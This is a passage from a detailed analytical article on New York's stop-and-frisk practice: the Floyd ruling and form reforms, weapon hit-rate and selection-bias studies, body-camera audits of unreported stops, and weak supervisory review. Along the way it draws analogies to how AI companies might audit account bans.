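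She also argued that a close match between the race of the people stopped and the race of suspects could itself be a sign of profiling. Gonzalez ticked "Fits Description" on 132 of his 134 forms, but indicated that none of the stops came from a radio call, a victim's report or an ongoing investigation. His supervisor explained that Gonzalez was working from descriptions of local offenders, such as a group of Black males aged 14 to 19 wanted for robberies. Of the people he stopped, 128 were Black or Hispanic, which was close to their 93 percent share of the precinct's suspects and far above their 60 percent share of its residents. An officer who stops people because they resemble suspects will look fair when his stops are compared with the suspect population.

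Fagan's benchmark is also imperfect, because the people who live in an area are not necessarily the people on its streets at midnight. The city noted that researchers had no generally accepted benchmark for such comparisons. Still, his results did not depend on one choice of area or period. After he controlled for crime, the number of police on patrol and other factors, officers were more likely to stop Black and Hispanic people than white people, even in low-crime, racially mixed and mostly white areas. This is good evidence of a racial disparity that crime rates do not explain. In finding that the disparity was intentional, the judge also relied on testimony that commanders had told officers to stop "the right people", which in practice meant young Black and Hispanic men.

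### The form she ordered

In a separate opinion the same day, also titled *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (2013), the judge let the police continue stop-and-frisk but ordered them to change how they used and recorded it. She appointed Peter Zimroth, a former chief lawyer for the city, as an independent monitor to help design the reforms and report publicly on them every six months.

The new UF-250 had to include a space for officers to explain the basis for the stop in their own words. The form could keep a simpler set of checkboxes, but officers would have to give details for any vague box they ticked. An officer who ticked "Furtive Movements" would describe the movement and why it was suspicious. An officer who ticked "High Crime Area" would give the area's boundaries and the reason for thinking the suspected crime was common there. Samuel Walker, an expert on police accountability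 who testified for the plaintiffs, said three lines of text would usually be enough. Oakland and Philadelphia already had such a space on their forms.

The order also required officers to explain any frisk or search separately, writing down why they thought the person was armed and dangerous. Officers had come to treat a frisk as a routine part of a stop, and a form that covered only the stop did nothing to correct this. The judge also recommended that any card given to the person stopped state the reasons for the stop, the officers' badge numbers and how to complain.

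None of this would help if supervisors kept checking only for blank fields. Scheindlin saw an urgent need for rules requiring sergeants to consider whether a stop was lawful whenever they witnessed, reviewed or discussed one, and left the details to the monitor and the parties. She had reason to doubt that telling officers to write more would be enough. The chief of patrol had issued such an order in March 2013, two weeks before the trial, and she gave it little weight. When police staff checked forty forms for compliance, every form had a matching memo-book entry, but sixteen of the entries gave no adequate reason for the stop. Mummolo later found that stops recovered weapons at a higher rate after the order.

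A federal appeals court suspended the ruling on 31 October 2013, and in its *Motion Information Statement* (2013), the City of New York asked that court to vacate the August orders altogether. The reforms went ahead later. The docket on Justia's *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* page shows that Judge Analisa Torres approved the monitor's recommendations for the police stop procedure in August 2015. Zimroth, the monitor, died in November 2021, and Torres (2022) appointed Mylan Denerstein to succeed him.

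The boxes were enough to help prove a case against the department because the judge did not have to decide which of the 200,000 people had a valid grievance. Officers ticked "High Crime Area" on a steady 55 percent of forms, in safe and dangerous neighborhoods alike, which shows a habit regardless of what happened at any one stop. A single form with that box ticked proves almost nothing about the stop, because some of the people Gonzalez stopped may have been casing a building, and his forms for them would look just like the others. If an AI company recorded only a policy category for each ban, such as "violent activity", with no facts attached, a reviewer could likewise find suspicious patterns across thousands of bans but could not tell whether any one user deserved to lose the account.

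## Hit rates: testing whether the suspicion was any good

Fagan's coding tested whether the reasons on a form would justify a stop if they were true, but not whether the suspicion was correct. To test that, researchers used the part of the form where the officer recorded the result of the stop.

The hit rate is the share of stops in which the officer finds what he or she suspected. Suppose one officer stops 200 people on suspicion of carrying weapons and finds weapons on six of them, a hit rate of 3 percent. A second officer stops 40 people on the same suspicion and finds weapons on four, a hit rate of 10 percent. The second officer has caught two fewer armed people but has stopped 36 unarmed people, compared with the first officer's 194.

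Courts judge a stop by what the officer knew beforehand, so a hit or a miss does not change whether it was lawful. Over hundreds of stops, though, chance matters less, and a hit rate near zero suggests that the officers had little evidence for their suspicions.

Researchers also compare hit rates between racial groups. *No Runs, Few Hits, and Many Errors*, an analysis of New York stops from 2004 to 2012, starts from the economic argument that an unbiased officer who wants to find as much as possible will cut back on stopping any group with a lower hit rate, until the rates are equal. If the hit rate for Black people is still lower, officers are probably stopping them on weaker grounds.

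This comparison can mislead because it uses averages. Suppose officers stop anyone, of any race, who has at least a 5 percent chance of carrying a weapon. Half the white people they stop have a 5 percent chance, and the other half have a knife handle showing and a 35 percent chance, so the white hit rate is 20 percent. If nearly all the Black people they stop have a chance close to 5 percent, the two hit rates will be far apart even though the officers applied the same standard to everyone. A fair test has to compare people in similar circumstances.

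### RAND and the choice of benchmark

The NYPD asked RAND, a research organization, whether the racial imbalance in its stops came from bias. The New York City Police Foundation paid for Greg Ridgeway's report, *Analysis of Racial Disparities* (2007), which covered more than 500,000 stops from 2006. Of the people stopped, 53 percent were Black, 29 percent Hispanic and 11 percent white. Ridgeway compared these shares with several benchmarks.

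| Benchmark | Stops of Black people | Stops of Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| City residents | 50 percent more than expected | As expected |
| People arrested | About as expected | 6 percent more |
| Suspects in crime descriptions | 20 to 30 percent fewer | 5 to 10 percent more |

Depending on the benchmark, the police appeared to be stopping far too many Black people or too few. Ridgeway considered the resident population the least reliable benchmark, because it reflects neither who commits crimes nor who crosses paths with the police. Arrests may reflect the same bias as stops, because the police make both. Descriptions of suspects are a fair benchmark only if the police are equally likely to encounter suspects of every race. Ridgeway called all such comparisons questionable six years before the experts in *Floyd* disagreed over which benchmark to use.

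He then compared officers with colleagues who worked in the same places, at the same times and on the same assignments. Among the 2,756 officers who made the most stops, five stopped substantially more Black people than their colleagues did, and ten stopped substantially more Hispanic people. Comparing officers with one another cannot detect a bias that the whole department shares. The comparison also left out 15,855 officers, most of whom had made too few stops to compare.

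The results of the stops could be used to test for racial disparities without relying on benchmarks. In the raw figures, white people who were frisked were 70 percent more likely to have a weapon than Black people who were frisked. When Ridgeway compared stops made in similar circumstances, the difference nearly vanished. Officers had found eight weapons per 1,000 frisks of white people and seven per 1,000 frisks of Black people. RAND concluded that the racial disparities were much smaller than they appeared in the raw numbers, and that the department did not need to restructure the practice on a large scale.

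Equal hit rates across races are reassuring, but officers may still be frisking everyone on equally poor grounds. By these figures, they found no weapon on more than 99 percent of the people they frisked. The hit rate in *Floyd* was hardly better, with weapons found in 1.5 percent of frisks.

### The chance of finding a weapon

Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice*, estimated how likely each stop was to find a weapon, given what the officer knew beforehand. They began with 760,502 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which the suspected crime was criminal possession of a weapon. Finding a weapon is a better measure of success than making an arrest, because a weapon is either there or not, and finding one confirms the suspicion the officer stated. Officers have discretion over arrests and may make one for something unrelated, such as drug possession.

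The researchers fitted a statistical model to 301,513 of these stops, from 2009 and 2010. They gave it only facts from the form that an officer could have known beforehand: the time and place, the person's sex, race, age and build, how long the officer had watched, whether there had been a radio call, and the reasons ticked. They added the precinct and the rate at which nearby stops had found weapons the year before. The model, a logistic regression, adds up a weight for each fact and each pair of facts to get a score *s*, then converts the score into a probability:

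P(weapon) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of −4.6 means a chance of about 1 percent. In a simpler version of the model, ticking "suspicious object" added 2.6 to the score, which would raise −4.6 to −2.0 and the chance to about 12 percent.

They then applied the model to 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012, which they had not used to fit it. Its estimates closely matched the rates at which officers found weapons. Given one stop where officers found a weapon and one where they did not, the model rated the first higher 83 percent of the time.

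Officers found a weapon in 3 percent of these stops. In 43 percent of the stops, the chance of finding one was below 1 percent from the start, and in 19 percent it was below half a percent. Most of the weapons were knives, and the chance of finding a gun was below 1 percent in 95 percent of the stops.

Courts had not set a numerical threshold for reasonable suspicion, and Goel and colleagues did not claim that 43 percent of the stops were illegal. Still, Fagan had classed only about 6 percent of stops as apparently unjustified. The two figures cover different sets of stops, but the gap suggests that many combinations of checked boxes looked adequate on paper but predicted almost nothing.

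| Weapon stops, 2011 to 2012 | Black people | Hispanic people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer found a weapon | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| Chance was below 1 percent | 49% | 34% | 19% |

Much of the racial gap in hit rates came from where officers made stops. They concentrated on high-crime areas where most residents were Black or Hispanic, and they stopped people of every race there on weaker grounds, particularly in public housing. The hit rate for white people was about 4.5 times the rate for Black people across the city, but on average twice the rate for Black people within the same area.

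For each stop of a Black person, the researchers estimated the chance of finding a weapon if the person had been white and everything else on the form had stayed the same. This estimate averaged 3.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the actual stops. Officers therefore seem to have required less evidence to stop a Black person. The data cannot show whether they did so out of prejudice or because they wrongly believed that Black people were more likely to be armed.

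Officers could have found half of the weapons by making only the 6 percent of stops with the highest estimated chances of finding one, and 90 percent of the weapons by making 58 percent of the stops. Because officers can't run a regression on the street, the researchers also devised a rule simple enough to remember. A suspicious object counts for three points, a suspicious bulge for one, and sights or sounds of criminal activity for one. The officer makes the stop only if the total reaches a threshold set for the area. This rule would have found half the weapons with 8 percent of the stops. "Furtive Movements" and "High Crime Area", two of the boxes officers ticked most often, count for no points because they did not improve the prediction.

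Police might object that stops deter people from carrying weapons, whether or not officers find any. Goel and colleagues answered that officers had given suspicion of a weapon as their reason for the stops, and that an effective practice can still be illegal. In *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues later weighed the costs and benefits of stops in New York and Nashville, and found that the stops fell disproportionately on communities of color without achieving their public-safety goals. Some stops may also look weaker than they were because officers noticed things that the form did not capture. But the law requires officers to be able to state their grounds, so a department can hardly defend its stops with reasons that nobody could write down.

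The timing of the paperwork is a harder problem, because officers filled out the form after they knew the result. An officer who has just found a knife may remember a suspicious object more readily than one who has found a phone. If so, the forms made successful stops look more promising than they had seemed on the street, and failed stops less promising, so the figures of 43 and 6 percent may both be exaggerated. The overall hit rate of 3 percent does not depend on the stated reasons.

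The hit rate can rise while the number of weapons found falls. In the last four months of 2013, after the *Floyd* ruling, officers recorded 3,985 weapon stops, compared with 33,683 in the same months of 2012. The hit rate rose from 3 to 11 percent, but these figures imply that officers found about 440 weapons, down from about 1,000.

### The order of March 2013

The hit rate had started to rise before the ruling. Mummolo traced the change to the order of 5 March 2013 requiring officers to hand in their written reasons. The plaintiffs in *Floyd* had asked the court for a similar reform only the day before, so officers had little chance to change their behavior in anticipation.

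Mummolo used an interrupted time series, a method that looks for a sudden break at a known date. Crime and staffing may change over months, but they rarely jump overnight. In simplified form, his equation was:

weapon = a + t × order + trend + error

"Weapon" is 1 if police found a weapon during the stop and 0 if they did not. "Order" is 0 before 5 March and 1 from that day on. The trend allows the hit rate to follow a different curve on each side of the date, and *t* is the jump between the two curves.

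His highest estimate of the jump, about 5 percentage points, is the difference between the averages before and after, so it includes any effects of later events such as the *Floyd* ruling and the election of a mayor who opposed stop-and-frisk. The estimates that allow for trends are more believable. The lowest of these, 1 point, would still be a rise of more than a quarter from the earlier rate of 3.5 percent.

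Officers could have produced both this jump and the fall in weapon stops by changing their paperwork rather than whom they stopped. They might have relabeled failed weapon stops as stops for other crimes. But stops for other crimes also fell, and the share of them that turned up weapons hardly changed, although adding many failed stops should have lowered it. Officers might instead have stopped filing forms when they found nothing. Mummolo thought this unlikely, particularly for officers in uniform, because anyone who complained could identify them and a missing form would count against them. Uniformed officers made about 70 percent of the stops, and their hit rate jumped by nearly as much as the overall rate. This is good evidence against unreported stops but doesn't rule them out, because officers had often skipped the form in the past.

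The hit rate also didn't rise simply because officers were making fewer stops. Weapon stops had already fallen sharply in 2012 without much change in the hit rate. The order seems to have made officers more selective, even though many of their written reasons were still poor. An officer who expects a superior to read his notes may skip a weak stop even if he explains his other stops badly.

Homicides did not jump after the order. But the number of weapons found fell over the following months and years, and Mummolo could not rule out a delayed effect.

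### The people officers left alone

All these studies rely on records of people whom officers stopped. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how misleading such records can be when officers choose whom to stop partly by race. The paper is mainly about studies of what officers do after a stop begins, such as using force.

Suppose officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people. In each group, 100 are fighting and 300 are fidgeting. The officers stop everyone who is fighting. They also stop the Black people who are fidgeting, but not the white people who are. They use force against 40 percent of the people fighting and 10 percent of the people they stop for fidgeting.

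| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by officers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped for fighting | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped for fidgeting | 0 | 300 |
| Subjected to force | 40 | 70 |
| Force per recorded stop | 40% | 17.5% |
| Force per person seen | 4% | 7% |

Thirty Black people experienced force that they would have escaped if they had been white. A researcher with only the stop records would still conclude that officers treat Black people more gently, because the records omit the 300 white people who fidgeted but were not stopped, and the many minor stops of Black people lower the average rate of force against them.

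Knox and colleagues derived a correction. It needs one number that the records do not contain, the share of recorded stops of Black people that officers would not have made if the person had been white. They call this share ρ (rho). In the example it is 300 out of 400, or 0.75. The corrected difference in force is the recorded difference plus ρ times the rate of force in stops of white people:

(17.5 − 40) + 0.75 × 40 = 7.5 percentage points

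Applied to the 400 stops of Black people, 7.5 percent gives the 30 extra uses of force.

For New York they took an estimate of ρ, 0.32, from an earlier analysis of stops and arrests by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, and checked it against the hit rates in *Precinct or Prejudice*. Of every 1,000 Black people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, 25 had one. At the 3.8 percent rate for white people in similar circumstances, officers would have needed only about 660 stops to find 25 weapons. So officers would not have made at least 340 of the 1,000 stops if the person had been white, and the number is higher if any of those extra stops found a weapon.

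The researchers then reanalyzed the economist Roland Fryer's study of police force, which used about five million New York stops from 2003 to 2013. The usual method implied that 10 percent of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people would not have happened if they had been white. Their corrected figure was 39 percent. The researchers' paper has since had two small corrections. *Erratum* (2020) replaced a misquoted result. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some estimates for Black people, which changed the numbers slightly but did not change the conclusions.

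The correction assumes that every use of force leaves a record, which is hard to accept given cases like that of Leroy Downs, whom officers pushed against a fence without filing a form. It also assumes that officers encounter Black and white people in comparable circumstances once the researcher has accounted for the facts on the form. The 39 percent figure is therefore uncertain. But the usual method assumes that officers never choose whom to stop by race, and the evidence from New York makes that assumption much less plausible.

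Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, accepted the problem but preferred a different measure. They warned that an average taken only over people the police stopped can show bias in the wrong direction, even if officers discriminate against the same group both in stopping people and in using force. They proposed comparing each group's risk of force among everyone the police see. To get this ratio, a researcher multiplies the ratio of force rates in the records by a factor for how overrepresented Black people are among the stops. In the example, the recorded ratio is 17.5 to 40, or about 0.44. Officers saw equal numbers of each group but stopped four times as many Black people, so the factor is 4. Multiplying the two gives 1.75, which matches the true risks of 7 and 4 percent.

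Their method avoids estimating ρ but requires knowing the racial makeup of the people officers see. Zhao and colleagues used population and police-contact surveys as rough substitutes, and found that ignoring the missing encounters might understate the effect of race on the risk of force by a factor of ten or more. Neither survey counts the people officers notice and leave alone, so this method is open to the same dispute over benchmarks.

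Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) gave a more optimistic reply in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. They considered prosecutors, who decide whether to charge people the police have already arrested. Even if the arrests were biased, a researcher can test the charging decisions for bias by comparing similar case files, if the files contain everything relevant that the prosecutors saw. In the example above, a researcher who compared only people stopped for fighting would correctly find no bias in the decision to use force, but would miss the bias in whom officers stopped. An auditor could use the same approach to test the human reviewers at an AI company, even if its software had flagged users unfairly, as long as the auditor could see what the reviewers saw.

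Better records of the earlier stage would help more than any correction. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) added 19.5 million emergency calls to New York's stop data for 2018 to 2020. About 62 percent of the 34,009 recorded stops began with a call, and calls leave a record even when no stop follows. For stops that began when an officer noticed someone, there is still no record of the people officers noticed but did not stop. Knox and colleagues suggested studying traffic stops instead, because highway cameras can record every passing car, including those the police do not stop.

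### What would count as a hit for a ban

AI companies could check the suspicion behind some bans as directly as an officer checks for a weapon. If software flags an uploaded image because it matches known child abuse material, a trained reviewer can establish whether the match is right. If a company suspects that an account belongs to someone it has already banned, payment records may show whether it does. A hit rate for such bans would mean much the same as it does for weapon stops, but the company would have to count only what it originally suspected. If it banned someone for planning violence and later discovered that the account was sending spam, the spam would not count as a hit.

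Most usage-policy violations can't be tested this way, because the conversation is both the reason for the ban and the evidence. If staff ban a user for asking how to build a bomb, there is nothing further to search. The company could have a second person read the conversation without knowing the first decision, and count how often the two agree. This would show whether staff apply the rule consistently, but not whether they are right, since two reviewers can both mistake a novelist for a bomber. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the second reviewer knows about the ban. Successful appeals can reveal some mistakes, but only among users who appeal.

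Predictions of violence are the hardest to test because a banned user who never attacks anyone may have been harmless, changed his mind or moved to another chatbot. The city's expert in *Floyd* similarly said that some people released after a stop might have been about to commit a crime. A referral to the police can produce a hit if officers find a weapon or a plan and tell the company.

Even a careful company would ban many users by mistake, because few people who talk about violence are planning any. If it bans 1,000 users as potential attackers and 10 of them were planning attacks, its hit rate is 1 percent, the level that looked so poor for weapon stops. Whether stopping 10 attackers is worth 990 mistaken bans depends on how much harm the bans cause and prevent, which the hit rate doesn't measure.

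An AI company could still learn more than the NYPD could. Goel and his colleagues had to reconstruct the strength of an officer's suspicion from boxes the officer ticked afterwards. If a company's software scores each flag, the company can save the score before anyone reviews the case and later check whether high-scoring flags were right more often than low-scoring ones. The company may also still have the conversations its software did not flag. From a random sample of these, it could estimate how much the software misses and whether it flags some groups of users, such as those writing in a particular dialect, for things it lets pass from others. However, staff would have to read the private conversations of people nobody suspects.

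## Checking the reports against body-camera video

When Scheindlin decided *Floyd*, the only record of most stops was the one the officer wrote. Her order on reforms required a one-year pilot of body-worn cameras, partly to create records that did not depend on anyone's account.

The Independent Monitor's *Resource Hub* describes the pilot, a randomized trial that the monitor and the NYPD began in 2017. About 1,300 officers on evening shifts in 20 precincts wore cameras for a year, and researchers compared them with officers without cameras in 20 similar precincts. Because chance decided which precincts got cameras, differences in crime or staffing were unlikely to explain the results. Assigning whole precincts also meant that officers in the comparison group did not work beside partners who wore cameras.

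The monitor's report on the trial, published in November 2020, found that officers with cameras filed almost 40 percent more stop reports than officers without them, and that a smaller share of their reported stops were lawful. The cameras probably led officers to report doubtful stops that they would otherwise have left unrecorded, because video of those stops now existed, rather than to stop more people on weaker grounds. If so, the precincts with cameras had a lower share of lawful stops in their reports because their records were more complete.

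More than 24,000 members of the department now wear cameras, and the monitor's team uses the videos to look for stops that have no report and to check existing reports.

### Finding stops that left no report

Officers label each video of an investigative encounter with its level on the *De Bour* ladder. Denerstein (2024), in the *Twenty-Second Report of the Independent Monitor*, explains how her team searched these videos for stops. Each quarter the team drew 50 videos labeled Level 1, 100 labeled Level 2, 25 labeled Level 3 and 50 without a level. Reviewers watched each one and decided whether it showed a Terry stop. After the NYPD gave its view, the team made a final decision and checked whether the officer had filed a report. In 2023 the NYPD accepted more than nine in ten of the stops the monitor identified.

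The team sampled extra Level 2 videos because it expected to find most of the missing stops there. An officer who labels a stop as Level 2, by mistake or to avoid paperwork, doesn't file a stop report. The 2023 results matched this expectation.

| Officer's label | Videos that year | Videos watched | Stops found | Stops with a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3,923,556 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 19,767 | 400 | 52 | 9 |
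| Level 3 | 27,985 | 100 | 64 | 62 |
| No level | 756,328 | 200 | 7 | 2 |

Officers who called an encounter a stop nearly always filed the report. When they called it something else, they seldom did.

Of the 125 stops, 74 (59 percent) had a report. This figure describes only the sample, because it gives Level 2 stops, most of them unreported, nearly six times too much weight relative to Level 3 stops. Each Level 2 video the team watched represented about 49 videos, while each Level 3 video represented about 280.

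Reweighting corrects for this. For each label, the calculation is:

estimated stops = all videos × (stops found / videos watched)

For Level 3, this gives about 17,900 videos of stops (27,985 × 64/100), and about 17,350 of them had a report. For Level 2, it gives about 2,570 videos of stops, and about 445 of them had a report. Across these two levels, 61 percent of the stops in the sample had a report, or 87 percent after reweighting.

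However, the reviewers found two stops in 200 Level 1 videos. That is only 1 percent, but 1 percent of 3.9 million videos is about 39,000. One more stop in the sample would have raised the estimate by almost 20,000 videos. Several officers may also film the same encounter. Denerstein calculated that if five cameras recorded each encounter, the Level 1 and unlabeled videos from 2023 would contain about 13,000 stops.

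Critics of the police used a much larger number. In the Center for Constitutional Rights' *New Monitor's Report Shows Vast Underreporting of Stops by NYPD* (2024), a staff attorney said that up to 40,000 stops a year might be going unreported. This appears to be the Level 1 estimate with every video counted as a separate stop. It also doesn't account for the report that officers filed for one of the two Level 1 stops in the sample.

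### The corrected estimate for 2025

In the Corrected Thirty-Third Report of 6 October 2026, the Independent Monitor estimated the share of stops citywide that officers had reported. Of the stops in the 2025 video sample, 74 percent had a report. After reweighting, the figure was 82 percent, with more than 5,500 stops unreported. If 5,500 is 18 percent of the total, officers made about 30,500 stops in 2025 and reported about 25,000 of them.

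Some sources give a higher figure of almost 10,000 unreported stops. The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Continues to Flout Oversight, Fails to Report Almost 10K Stops* presumably relied on the report's first version. Lau (2026), in *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor*, still gave the higher figure two days after the correction.

Reweighting also changes the picture of whether the police have improved.

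| Year | Stops in the sample with a report | Citywide estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69% | 60% |
| 2023 | 59% | Between 60% and 82% |
| 2024 | 61% | 82% |
| 2025 | 74% | 82% |

Reporting improved by 13 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 in the sample, but it did not improve in the citywide estimate. Reweighting does not always favor the police, since it lowered the figure for 2022. The citywide estimates are the right ones for judging the department as a whole, but a few Level 1 videos can change them a lot.

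Some published figures differ for simpler reasons. The *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026) gave 71 percent for 2025, which matches the average of the first three quarters. Including the last quarter would have raised it to 74. *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) reported that 18 percent of stops in that last quarter had no report. This equals the citywide estimate for the whole year only by coincidence. The quarterly figure is unweighted and based on 38 stops, seven of them unreported, and one more missing report would have made it 21 percent.

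These estimates exclude stops that officers did not film, and Denerstein sees no practical way to count them. The early audits also missed stops whose video officers had filed under a label other than "investigative encounter", although the team has since added videos labeled as crimes in progress. The true number of missing reports is therefore probably higher than estimated, but nobody knows by how much.

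The missing reports also make it harder to say how many stops were lawful. The monitor judged roughly 90 percent of reported stops lawful in 2025. If officers reported 25,000 stops and left 5,500 unreported, the lawful share of all stops could be from 74 percent, if every unreported stop was unlawful, to 92 percent, if every one was lawful. Video alone often cannot show whether an unreported stop was lawful, because a reviewer also needs to know the officer's reasons, which no one wrote down.

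### Retired judges and an AI study

Reviewers outside the monitor's team have also examined the videos. For a court-approved study by the Institute for State and Local Governance (ISLG) at the City University of New York, retired New York State judges reviewed videos from the spring of 2022 and the related paperwork. According to Denerstein's year-end letter, they found 46 percent of self-initiated stops unconstitutional. Officers make these stops based on what they see, without a radio call or a witness. Police supervisors had identified only 1 percent of all stops as unconstitutional. The researchers also tested whether Black and Hispanic people were more likely than others in similar situations to be stopped unconstitutionally, but the results were inconclusive.

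ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025) found that officers had failed to file a report for 23 percent of the people they stopped, even in encounters they had themselves categorized as stops. This seems to contradict the monitor's finding that 97 percent of the Level 3 stops in her 2022 sample had a report. The figures may differ because ISLG counted people and the monitor counted encounters. If officers stop three friends and file one report, the encounter counts as reported, but two of the friends have no record of their stop. Among encounters that officers had categorized as less than a stop, the judges found undocumented stops in 3 percent, close to the monitor's figures for Level 1 and unlabeled videos.

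Reviewing videos by hand is slow. In 2023 the monitor's team watched 900 of about 4.7 million, or roughly one in 5,000. Researchers who began the work at Stanford University therefore used AI to analyze recordings from 2022 to 2024. They analyzed what officers said and how they said it for signs of whether an encounter was constitutional. They also tested whether machine-learning models could identify possible unreported stops, and examined how officers asked people to consent to a search.

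An order such as "don't move" is good evidence that the person was not free to leave, so software that searches for such language could help reviewers find stops hidden among the millions of Level 1 videos. The software would be less useful for judging whether a stop was justified, because that depends on what the officer saw before the stop and may not have said aloud. People would still have to check the videos it selected and a random sample of those it did not.

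### The fall in reported stops

The police department's main defense is that it now stops far fewer people. A spokesperson told the New York Amsterdam News in August 2026 that reported stops had fallen from over 680,000 in 2011 to under 30,000 in 2025. The spokesperson acknowledged "more work to be done" and said the department was collaborating with the monitor. Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber had made a similar case to the City Council, adding that the department had rewritten its policies and overhauled its training (citymeetings.nyc, *Federal monitorship and progress on Level 3 encounters*, 2024).

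Missing reports cannot explain a fall of this size. Even if officers had failed to report 40,000 stops in 2025, the highest number anyone has suggested, the total would have been under 70,000, still about 90 percent below the 2011 figure. Officers also failed to report some stops in 2011, so the real fall may have been larger.

There are probably far fewer unlawful stops as well. If about one in ten reported stops was unlawful in 2025, that makes fewer than 3,000 for the year. Scheindlin's minimum of 200,000 over eight and a half years averages more than 23,000 a year.

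But the smaller total doesn't resolve the monitor's complaint. Officers initiate nearly half of reported stops themselves, and in the first half of 2025 the monitor found 21 percent of these unlawful, compared with 3 percent of stops that followed a radio call. The department has acknowledged that under-reporting is a problem and is working on a plan to address it. Karina Tefft of the Legal Aid Society told the New York Amsterdam News that the city was "far past the point of this needing to be corrected".

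### Who approves the stops

Every stop report goes to a supervisor. Precincts and other commands also inspect a sample of their own reports, and the police department's Quality Assurance Section audits them again. In her year-end letter, Denerstein compares the results with her own for the first half of 2025.

| Reviewer | Stops judged lawful | Frisks judged lawful | Searches judged lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
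| Supervisors | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Command executives | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Quality Assurance Section | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Monitor | 89% | 73% | 73% |

Of every 100 stops, the monitor found 11 unlawful and the supervisors found one. The figures were 27 and five for frisks, and 27 and six for searches. Supervisors therefore approved most of the unlawful searches, which intrude on a person more than a stop does.

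The monitor's method suggests that she is not too strict. Two members of her team compare each report with the video separately, and her deputy decides if they disagree (*Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor*, Denerstein, 2026). The police can object before she makes a final decision. Her team also accepts what the officer wrote unless the video clearly contradicts it, so they will usually believe an officer who claims to have seen a bulge if the camera was pointing elsewhere.

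This leniency matters because the scripts that Fagan and Geller found in the checkboxes now also appear in officers' written narratives. The monitor's team keeps finding the same phrases in reports of suspected weapon possession, such as "rectangular bulge" and "an L-shaped object resembling a weapon". Either phrase would justify a stop if true, and the team can rarely prove that a particular report is false.

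The outcomes of stops also give some support to the monitor's judgments. Her team reviewed 603 stops made in 2025 by specialized units, which look for guns and violent crime in high-crime areas. Officers made an arrest in 23 percent of the stops the reviewers judged lawful and 10 percent of those they judged unlawful. The reviewers may have seen the arrest on the video before deciding whether the stop was justified, which weakens this evidence.

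The department's own auditors have reached findings closer to the monitor's after years of working with her team, but they still miss many unlawful frisks. In the last quarter of 2025, the monitor judged 24 percent of frisks unlawful, compared with 11 percent for the auditors and 8 percent for supervisors. Denerstein described the auditors' results as generally in line with her own, although their rate for frisks was less than half of hers.

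Finding an unlawful stop did not usually lead to much. In the first half of 2025 the Quality Assurance Section judged 305 stops unlawful and passed its findings to the commands. They responded as follows:

| Response | Stops |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the officer | 150 |
| No action | 97 |
| Rejection of the finding | 29 |
| Entry in a performance-feedback system | 21 |
| Discipline | 8 |

Commands therefore disciplined officers in fewer than 3 percent of these cases, and in almost one in ten they overruled the auditors assigned to check them. An officer who misunderstood the law may need an explanation rather than punishment, but the Independent Monitor (2025) had already concluded that the department's usual remedy, more training, was ineffective. Some commanding officers excused problem behavior by calling the officer an "active cop".

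Firmer supervision seems to have improved reporting in Brooklyn South, a group of police precincts. Senior police officials summoned its commanders to a meeting in December 2024 after videos showed stops that officers had not reported. The commanders responded weakly, and a second review in January 2025 found similar failures. The department had removed one sergeant from a specialized team, partly over undocumented stops, but he or she was still working with that team and had failed to report a stop of three people. Before the third meeting, in March, commanders disciplined or reassigned repeat offenders and disbanded one team. Reviewers then found only two encounters, 1 percent of those they examined, in which officers had failed to complete a required stop report or search-consent form.

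The improvement fits Mummolo's finding that officers respond when superiors pay attention, but this is a single case without a comparison group. The improvement also did not last. Senior officials summoned the commanders again in January 2026 because the commanders were again failing to discipline repeat offenders.

Internal audits can also miss a whole unit. The NYPD set up Community Response Teams in 2022 to deal with problems such as illegal mopeds, but the teams came to stop people on the street much as other specialized units did. Eight teams each covered one of the boroughs into which the police divide the city, and a ninth worked citywide. The department's auditors sampled stops by borough and never included the citywide team, which belonged to a central bureau. In September 2025 the NYPD moved the other eight teams into the same central command, and after that the auditors checked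 none of those teams' stops either.

In *Failure of the NYPD to Audit Citywide Community Response Team Stops*, Denerstein (2026) told the court that the department had not audited the team's stops from March 2023 to 16 March 2026. The team had not carried out its own required inspections either. The monitor drew her samples from stops that the department had audited, so her published figures also left out these stops. She warned that the true share of lawful self-initiated stops was probably lower than she had reported.

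Her team then reviewed 100 stops that Community Response Team officers made in 2025. With these included, it judged 87 percent of the teams' sampled stops and 67 percent of their frisks lawful. The figures for officers outside the specialized units were 94 and 83 percent. The teams did somewhat better than the other specialized units on stops and slightly worse on frisks. The department had audited those other units throughout, but for three years neither the police nor the monitor could reliably compare the citywide team with them.

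A supervisor's signature on a stop report is therefore poor evidence that the stop was lawful. Outside reviewers who compared the reports with video found far more unlawful stops than supervisors did, but only the chain of command could discipline the officers, and it seldom did. An AI company should not count a team leader's approval of a ban as an independent check. An outside auditor would need to see the user's conversation and sample from a complete list of account closures, not from cases the company had already chosen to review. Someone at the company would also have to be accountable for what happened after the auditor found a mistake.

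## Recording minor encounters and erasing names

The monitor found most of the unreported stops in videos that officers had labeled as lesser encounters, which usually required little paperwork beyond the label.

In 2010 New York State barred the police from keeping an electronic database of the names of people they stopped and let go. In 2024 the New York City Council required officers to also record encounters short of a stop.

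### The How Many Stops Act

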